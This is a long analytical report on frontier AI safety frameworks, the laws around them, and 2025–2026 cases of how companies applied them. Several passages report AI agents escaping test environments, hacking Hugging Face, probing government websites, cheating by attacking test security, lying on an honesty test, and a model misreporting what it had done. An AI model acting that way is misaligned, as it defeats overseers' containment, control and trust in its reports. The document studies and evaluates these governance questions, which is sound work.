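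For old aircraft, McDermid and Kelly warned against trying to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development. They recommended looking for hazards in the aircraft as it is now and deciding which need further work. This analysis can still change a product decades after its design. A reconstruction is more likely to explain why the existing design was reasonable, and if nobody remembers the real reasons, the writer has to guess them.

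Polishing a document can also hide how late the analysis was done. If the pump's analyst adds the training slides at the end and then arranges the file in the ideal order, the team will appear to have considered the overdose early and chosen training on its merits. The company can avoid this confusion by giving maintenance engineers the clean version and keeping the dated drafts for investigators to check.

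## What decisions are frontier safety frameworks supposed to control?

A company can avoid writing its safety case too late by deciding in advance what it will do if a product turns out to be dangerous. The developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, have published policies meant to work this way. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

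Each framework starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

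The results should determine whether the company continues training the model, lets its staff use it, or releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for these three stages. Protections during training and internal use matter because a model can do harm before release, for instance by breaking out of the restricted environment where the company runs it.

### One threshold from test to decision

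OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

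The framework sets out these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can ask for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts, and it judges all the evidence together.
3. If the model is Critical, OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.
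4. Staff write a report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, and assesses how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. This is much like an insulin pump's risk file.
5. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides.

The chief executive's side also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse a decision. The framework gives nobody outside the company a veto.

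The instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which it can do on paper. A separate rule requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

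In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It announced a rewrite in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated a model Critical for the first time, still using the 2025 threshold.

### Who decides at the other two companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate research.

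Anthropic assesses these dangers in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that competitors are creating anyway.

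Some of this analysis can come after the decision it describes. If Anthropic starts using a more dangerous model internally between reports, it has 30 days from recognising the danger to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, it must explain how it made the decision and state whether the decision still looks reasonable. This review could improve later decisions but comes too late to change the one it examines. The company may have done an unpublished assessment beforehand, since the officer's duties include approving deployments on the basis of risk assessments.

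Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It published the third version of its framework in September 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, but it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement.

### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

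GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's early policies committed the company to pause development and deployment, alone if necessary, when it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this unconditional promise. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

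The gap is widest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by a major state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, test its models' behaviour, publish Risk Reports that an outside expert has reviewed, and log all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

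Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused and the others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

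Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Defenders can reply that Anthropic's old promise was always revocable. The company could revise its policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

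Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company, but every competitor can make it too, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it says that outside bodies should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments. Until they do, the new policy controls less than the old one. Anthropic could judge that a model poses a serious risk, explain why it thinks the benefits are greater, obtain the required approvals, and release the model without breaking its policy. The old policy would have required it to add safeguards, pause, or publicly change the policy.

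### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties.

| Law | When it applies | What the company must disclose | What it must follow | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Its own published framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
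| The EU's AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Detailed documents to the EU's AI Office; some summaries to the public | The act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must explain how they set thresholds, test models, choose safeguards and protect model weights, but the law does not set the thresholds itself. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about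 whether the company is following its framework.

New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to match California's law closely. One difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can show compliance with it by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, developers agree to write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level. They must send the AI Office the framework and a report on each model. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

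The code's requirements are standard enough that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could write a sample framework for a hypothetical company. The sample has placeholders for the company's own details, and METR offers it as an example rather than an ideal (METR, 2025).

For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. None of the three laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, the way the FAA must approve an airliner. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but normally after the model is already on the market.

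### Why some companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate document written to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep that document focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and address other legal requirements elsewhere.

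OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two OpenAI documents differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
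| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Oversight | Safety committee of OpenAI's board | Also the board of OpenAI's Irish company, for the EU |

OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader in some respects than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It would cover a cyberattack that killed 200 people, which falls below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it sets no levels for that risk and describes its approach as exploratory.

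The most important difference is that only the voluntary policy requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the top level for cyberattacks until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording of that level is almost the same in both documents. Under the legal document, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

California requires a company to follow its published framework, and OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that applies. If OpenAI ignored the halt in its voluntary policy, it might not violate this requirement. This isn't entirely clear, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the voluntary policy for details of who makes decisions.

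Keeping two documents lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. But it also lets the company keep its most demanding promises out of the document that a court is most likely to enforce. To know what a framework controls, readers therefore have to check which document contains each promise.

### How researchers have scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria were based on risk management in older safety-critical industries and covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%.

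Most companies did not quantify how much risk they would accept, set a threshold for pausing development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The lack of a pause threshold is especially serious for documents that are supposed to control training decisions. The study came out before version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, and the other five a D or lower. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat from pausing, so its top grade for its framework reflects the weakness of its competitors' frameworks as much as the quality of its own.

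The index grades frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent checks. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

Both studies mainly judge what companies have written or disclosed. The index tries to grade companies' tests as well as their promises, but it relies on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. A company could raise its risk governance score by describing its committees more fully, without changing its decisions. Like the count of NHS safety files, these scores are more useful for finding missing documents than for judging whether existing ones changed anything.

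### How AI differs from older safety-critical software

AI developers write their own safety criteria, and so do makers of medical devices. ISO 14971, for example, leaves the maker of an insulin pump to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the pump's maker has to satisfy an outside standard for the rest of its process, and in many cases a regulator reviews the product before sale. An AI developer can rewrite both its criteria and the process that applies them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period, while IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, has not changed since 2015.

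Frequent revision can be a sign of learning. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, clarified its threshold for automated research, which a model could now reach if AI doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the policy's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). But the developer must also judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase. That is harder to check than whether a pump has refused a command for 25 units, which a tester can see at once. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

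AI developers also discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The pump's engineers can start from a list of its functions, but a list written before a model is trained would be incomplete. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get better results from it. If a model might perform worse in a test than in real use, OpenAI's framework calls for either better tests or a cautious estimate of its true ability.

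Early hazard analysis is still useful because, before training, a developer can decide whether the model will have internet access, who can stop the run and which dangerous material to leave out of the data. Leaving out the material comes closest to removing the hazard. Most of the other safeguards in OpenAI's framework, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, leave the dangerous ability in place and are meant to prevent its use. Safety engineers would normally prefer to remove the hazard, but this ability may be useful for defence as well as attack.

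OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these would be full safety cases. OpenAI admits that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

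Finally, AI products change quickly, so developers need something like a change impact analysis. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if a significant change, such as letting customers train the model further, makes the old reports inapplicable. A model derived from one that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safeguards unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This saves repeated work, but it depends on someone noticing when a small update has a large effect. Boeing similarly decided that its earlier assessment still covered MCAS after expanding the system.

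## Have frontier safety frameworks changed what AI companies did?

Frontier safety frameworks are promises about future decisions, and since 2025 companies have made enough of those decisions for outsiders to check some of the promises. OpenAI has paused training and withheld a finished model, and Anthropic has added safeguards it had never used before. But a company can take such steps because of a written rule, an accident, staff judgement or bad publicity, and then say it was following its framework. Dates help to tell these causes apart, because a threshold can't be the reason a company stopped work if the company didn't yet know that its model was near it.

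### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had given any earlier model. They followed ASL-3, one of the levels of safeguards in the company's policy at the time. ASL-3 safeguards were meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop skilled attackers who don't work for a government from stealing the model's weights.

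Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic did not yet know whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic describes its choice as a precaution that the policy allowed, but under the policy's wording, the uncertainty alone may have made the protections compulsory.

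The hazard was plausible. TIME reported that safety evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time of the launch.

Anthropic had a lot to build. It added classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need time to copy them out, which gives security staff a chance to notice. To set this limit, Anthropic had to learn how data flowed out of its systems, and it says this also made it better at detecting attacks.

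Anthropic started work on its ASL-3 protections early. Its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

This case fits "changed the design" among the five outcomes, and is the best evidence so far that a framework can do that. The policy named the danger and the standard of protection in advance, and Anthropic put the protections in place before release. Anthropic might have built classifiers without any policy, since no AI company wants its product linked to a biological attack. But the policy probably explains why the full set of protections was ready at launch for a model that might not have needed it. Most of these protections are outside the model itself, so a safety engineer would rank them closer to an automatic cut-off than to an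 inherently safe design.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more burdensome rule, its unconditional promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could have meant a ruinous slowdown (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

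With Opus 4, Anthropic could avoid the problem by adding the safeguards before it had settled what the model could do. That works when the safeguards are not too burdensome, but a company can't follow a rule that calls for a halt by halting every time it is unsure. Gallagher also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic kept the rule that took engineering time to follow, but dropped the one that could have made it fall behind the other leading developers.

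### What stopped work at OpenAI

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 are harder to explain, because accidents and thresholds came within weeks of each other. The dates below come from the company's posts and news reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that an unreleased model, Astra, may be Critical for cyberattacks. It pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules. |
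| August 18 | OpenAI reports that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run is still on hold. |
| August 28 | It restarts a large run. |
| September 1 | It rates Astra Critical. |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra. |
| September 20 | A research model escapes from a restricted training environment. |
| September 25 | OpenAI discloses that agents went beyond their instructions on government websites. Hours later, it announces a second pause. |
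| September 28 | It confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| October 1 | The second pause ends. |

OpenAI's August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The order of events suggests that the break-in caused the two-week pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes it as a response to the break-in. OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of August 6, so if Condon's date is right, the Critical threshold can't have triggered the pause.

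The restrictions on Astra are much more clearly tied to the written rule. Astra had taken no part in the break-in, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the Preparedness Framework as the reason for them. Based on a few days of tests, along with expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and automatic monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent.

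Following these rules took time and computing power. On August 18, a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt when a model is Critical. OpenAI acted earlier than this required, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, but it paused only the Astra work that failed the new security rules. It formally rated the model Critical 25 days later, by which time it already considered the safeguards good enough for release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days after that. By the company's own account, the framework's rule delayed parts of Astra's development but never stopped all of it.

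The model changed too. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where attacking the security systems around the test was a tempting way to cheat. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI based this test on the Hugging Face break-in, so the accident as well as the threshold shaped the product. OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost, since the limits on Astra prevent some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes.

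### The accident that the framework didn't cover

The July break-in shows a gap in the framework, which requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. Astra was the first Critical model, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models below that level. The attack happened during the company's own testing, which the framework's rules for those models didn't cover.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its released products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. It therefore probably had a working protection, which it used for customers but not for its own experiment. Its internal monitoring had concentrated on staff use of its models and on the largest training runs. The framework came in time to address this hazard but was wrong about it. In July, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal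 use before staff use a model widely, rather than afterwards.

The first repairs were also incomplete. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28 under new security rules. On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report links the second training pause to this escape, and that the company's kill switch failed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) also reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

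Reports differ on when the second pause began. Condon writes that the decision came hours after OpenAI's disclosure about government websites on September 25. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI says the pause ran from September 20 to October 1. Both can be right if the company stopped work on the 20th and announced it on the 25th. In that case, bad publicity about the government websites may have prompted the announcement but not the pause. But the evidence for the earlier date comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to prefer it.

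OpenAI was already under pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that, at a staff meeting, chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training frees computers for customers, so outsiders can't rule out a commercial benefit, although nothing suggests this was the motive.

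An accident therefore explains the September pause better than a written threshold does. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to its own judgement. The pause still led to a large change in frontier training, which now runs with no live internet connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models look for ways out, and they found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Cutting the connection comes closer to removing the hazard than adding another filter would, and testing the boundary this way can find flaws before they cause an accident.

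### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns about it during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the details from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

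Beaumont (2026) calls the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Zeff's account fits later events better, because the next model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195* newsletter, 2026).

In this case, test results stopped a product that was days or weeks from release, which the Navy's analysts failed to achieve with their positioning system. Publicity probably didn't cause the decision, because OpenAI made it before the public knew about it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says that the company confirmed the decision after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. But OpenAI had also just had two serious accidents with agents that exceeded their instructions, which would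 have made it hard to release a model that was worse in this respect.

The role of the written framework is less clear. OpenAI had said that because Astra was Critical, it needed both a very high standard of alignment (a model's tendency to do what people intend) and monitoring that could contain misaligned actions. GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed the alignment standard, but in the statement Beaumont quotes, Jain says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" without saying what score would have met it. If OpenAI set a pass mark before the tests, the case is strong evidence that written rules work. If Jain's team judged the results too poor after seeing them, it is evidence for having competent people with the power to stop a release. Either would be good news, but only a written pass mark would still bind the company if those people left.

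The decision also shows the value of testing each new version instead of assuming that earlier results still apply. GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's best-behaved model by the company's own measures, but its immediate successor behaved worse.

### Taking hacking material out of the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot made a change closer to the product itself when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

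Leaving material out comes close to removing the hazard, but it had only a small effect here. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

The decision was reportedly meant to limit misuse, but that doesn't show whether a required document prompted it. Moonshot had a practical reason to act even without one. It made the model's weights public on November 4, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. A change to training is one of the few safeguards that stays with the model. The case is therefore better evidence that companies can make such changes than that paperwork leads them to.

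### Releases that seemed to break the rules

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies follow their safety policies. Its best-known allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

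OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model can also work by itself over long periods. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. She mentions no ruling by a regulator and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. California's law already required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so whether OpenAI followed its own could also matter legally.

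Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it makes the safeguard depend on whether a model can work alone for long periods, which the company acknowledged it had no robust way to measure. The safeguard may therefore never apply, however dangerous the model becomes. On either reading, the document was written early enough to matter, but it was badly written if OpenAI is right, whereas the Midas Project's reading implies that the company ignored it.

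Google's dispute was about an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, released on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

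That inference may be wrong, and Google may have tested the new version thoroughly in private. But the first answer resembles Boeing's reasoning about the expanded MCAS. When a score more than doubles, the company should have to explain why the old evaluation is still valid.

The clearest apparent breach comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, it published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater with a coding agent, since it can act as well as talk. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a company simply ignoring its own rule, because the limit was unambiguous and only a week old. A later model, Grok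 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The company may have trained it to pass, which would be a real effect of the rule, but a score just under the limit would also be expected if developers had adjusted the model to the test.

### Safety reports that came after the model

Two cases from 2025 fit the outcome "late", based on the public record. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its first safety report on the model, a short model card, 22 days later, on April 16. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports Google's explanation that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and dated its model card 42 days later, on August 20. xAI also published its full framework that August, which Gallagher notes was six months after the company's own deadline.

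Google may have finished its tests in March and spent three weeks on the wording, so the late publication doesn't prove that the analysis was late. But customers and outside researchers still had no report to question while people were already using the model. The delay also makes the report less informative, because a company that writes after release knows which problems users have found and which nobody has noticed.

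### A weak report that was probably right

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

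A conclusion can be correct even if the argument for it is poor. Suppose an insulin pump's reservoir is too small to hold a dangerous dose for an adult. The risk file lists "user training" as the control for a tenfold overdose and rates the remaining risk acceptable. The rating is right, but only because the reservoir is small. If the company then fits a reservoir a hundred times larger and copies the entry into the new file, the rating will be wrong, and nothing in the entry will show it.

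The earlier example of a lenient review, which passed 95% of flawed designs and 99% of sound ones, shows the same effect. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a model that passes has a 0.96% chance of being dangerous, so a favourable report will nearly always be right. If 30% are dangerous, a model that passes still has a 29% chance. The review hardly changes the odds in either case, and its favourable reports are usually right in the first case because so few of the models are dangerous.

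METR's finding is therefore more worrying for later models than for those of July 2026, because the main reason for believing the risk is low gets weaker as models become more capable. The case for low risk then has to depend more on the safeguards and the report. A review published in October came too late to affect what Anthropic did in July, though it could affect the next report.

### The resignation of David Robinson

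By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the reports with what happened inside the company. But a broken culture could mean that managers ignored honest reports, or that they pressed staff to soften what they wrote. The criticism may not have been about the reports at all. The remark is a reason to look more closely at OpenAI's documents, but it doesn't prove that any particular one was false.

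OpenAI's reply has some support, since the company had paused training twice and withheld a model within about three months. But the pauses also fit Robinson's criticism, because both followed accidents that better controls might have prevented. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports the company more strongly, as OpenAI acted on test results before any customer had used the model.

### What happens before anyone outside is looking

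Most of these cases became public because a company announced something or a journalist found out. The public learned of the two-week pause after it was over. If OpenAI had quietly fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's problems before choosing a release date, the result would have been better, but outsiders would not know about the problems.

The largest gap in the evidence therefore concerns changes made before release. A safety team might persuade colleagues to leave out a dataset, remove a model's internet access or abandon a training run after an early test. None of this need appear in a system card, which describes the model the company ended up with. If frameworks work best at this stage, as hazard analysis does for other products, the public record makes them look less useful than they are. But the record could also omit warnings that managers rejected, tests that staff repeated until the model passed,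 and dangerous models that staff used for months. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and readers would learn more about the framework from how often they have done so than from its wording.

METR had a rare chance to compare public and unpublished evidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This case covers only one company and one kind of safeguard, but it is a reason not to assume that unpublished evidence is more favorable than what companies publish.

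Breaches are also easier to find at companies that publish more. The Midas Project built its case about GPT-5.3-Codex partly on an admission in OpenAI's safety report, and it could accuse xAI of exceeding a numerical limit only because xAI had published one. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek and Mistral still had no full safety framework. Because neither has one to breach, a count of alleged breaches would make them look like the most reliable companies in the industry.

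## What would keep frontier safety frameworks from becoming paperwork?

Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI set a pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra before testing it, or whether Google fully assessed the new version of Deep Think before releasing it. Better rules could answer such questions and make unwelcome results harder for managers to set aside. Six measures look promising, though the evidence for them comes mostly from older industries, because AI companies have used some of them for only a few months and others hardly at all. Hawkins's method for writing safety cases, which is not one of the six, could improve the analysis they depend on.

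### Setting the rule before the results arrive

A company that sees its test results before deciding which scores would delay a release can usually find a reason to call them good enough. By then the model is nearly finished and customers are waiting. If the company has already set that threshold in writing, it can still release a model that fails, but it has to overrule its own decision on the record.

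Boeing had no such rule when a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react, and it did not change the hazard rating. At Darlington, the regulator and the company agreed on the method before the redesign, which made the results harder to dispute. Because xAI had published a numerical limit for lying, outsiders could see that the company had exceeded it.

OpenAI does part of this by choosing the relevant test scores in advance, but its final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". People must therefore discuss a model that gets a high score, but they can still reach almost any conclusion about it.

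A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. A model can reach it if AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

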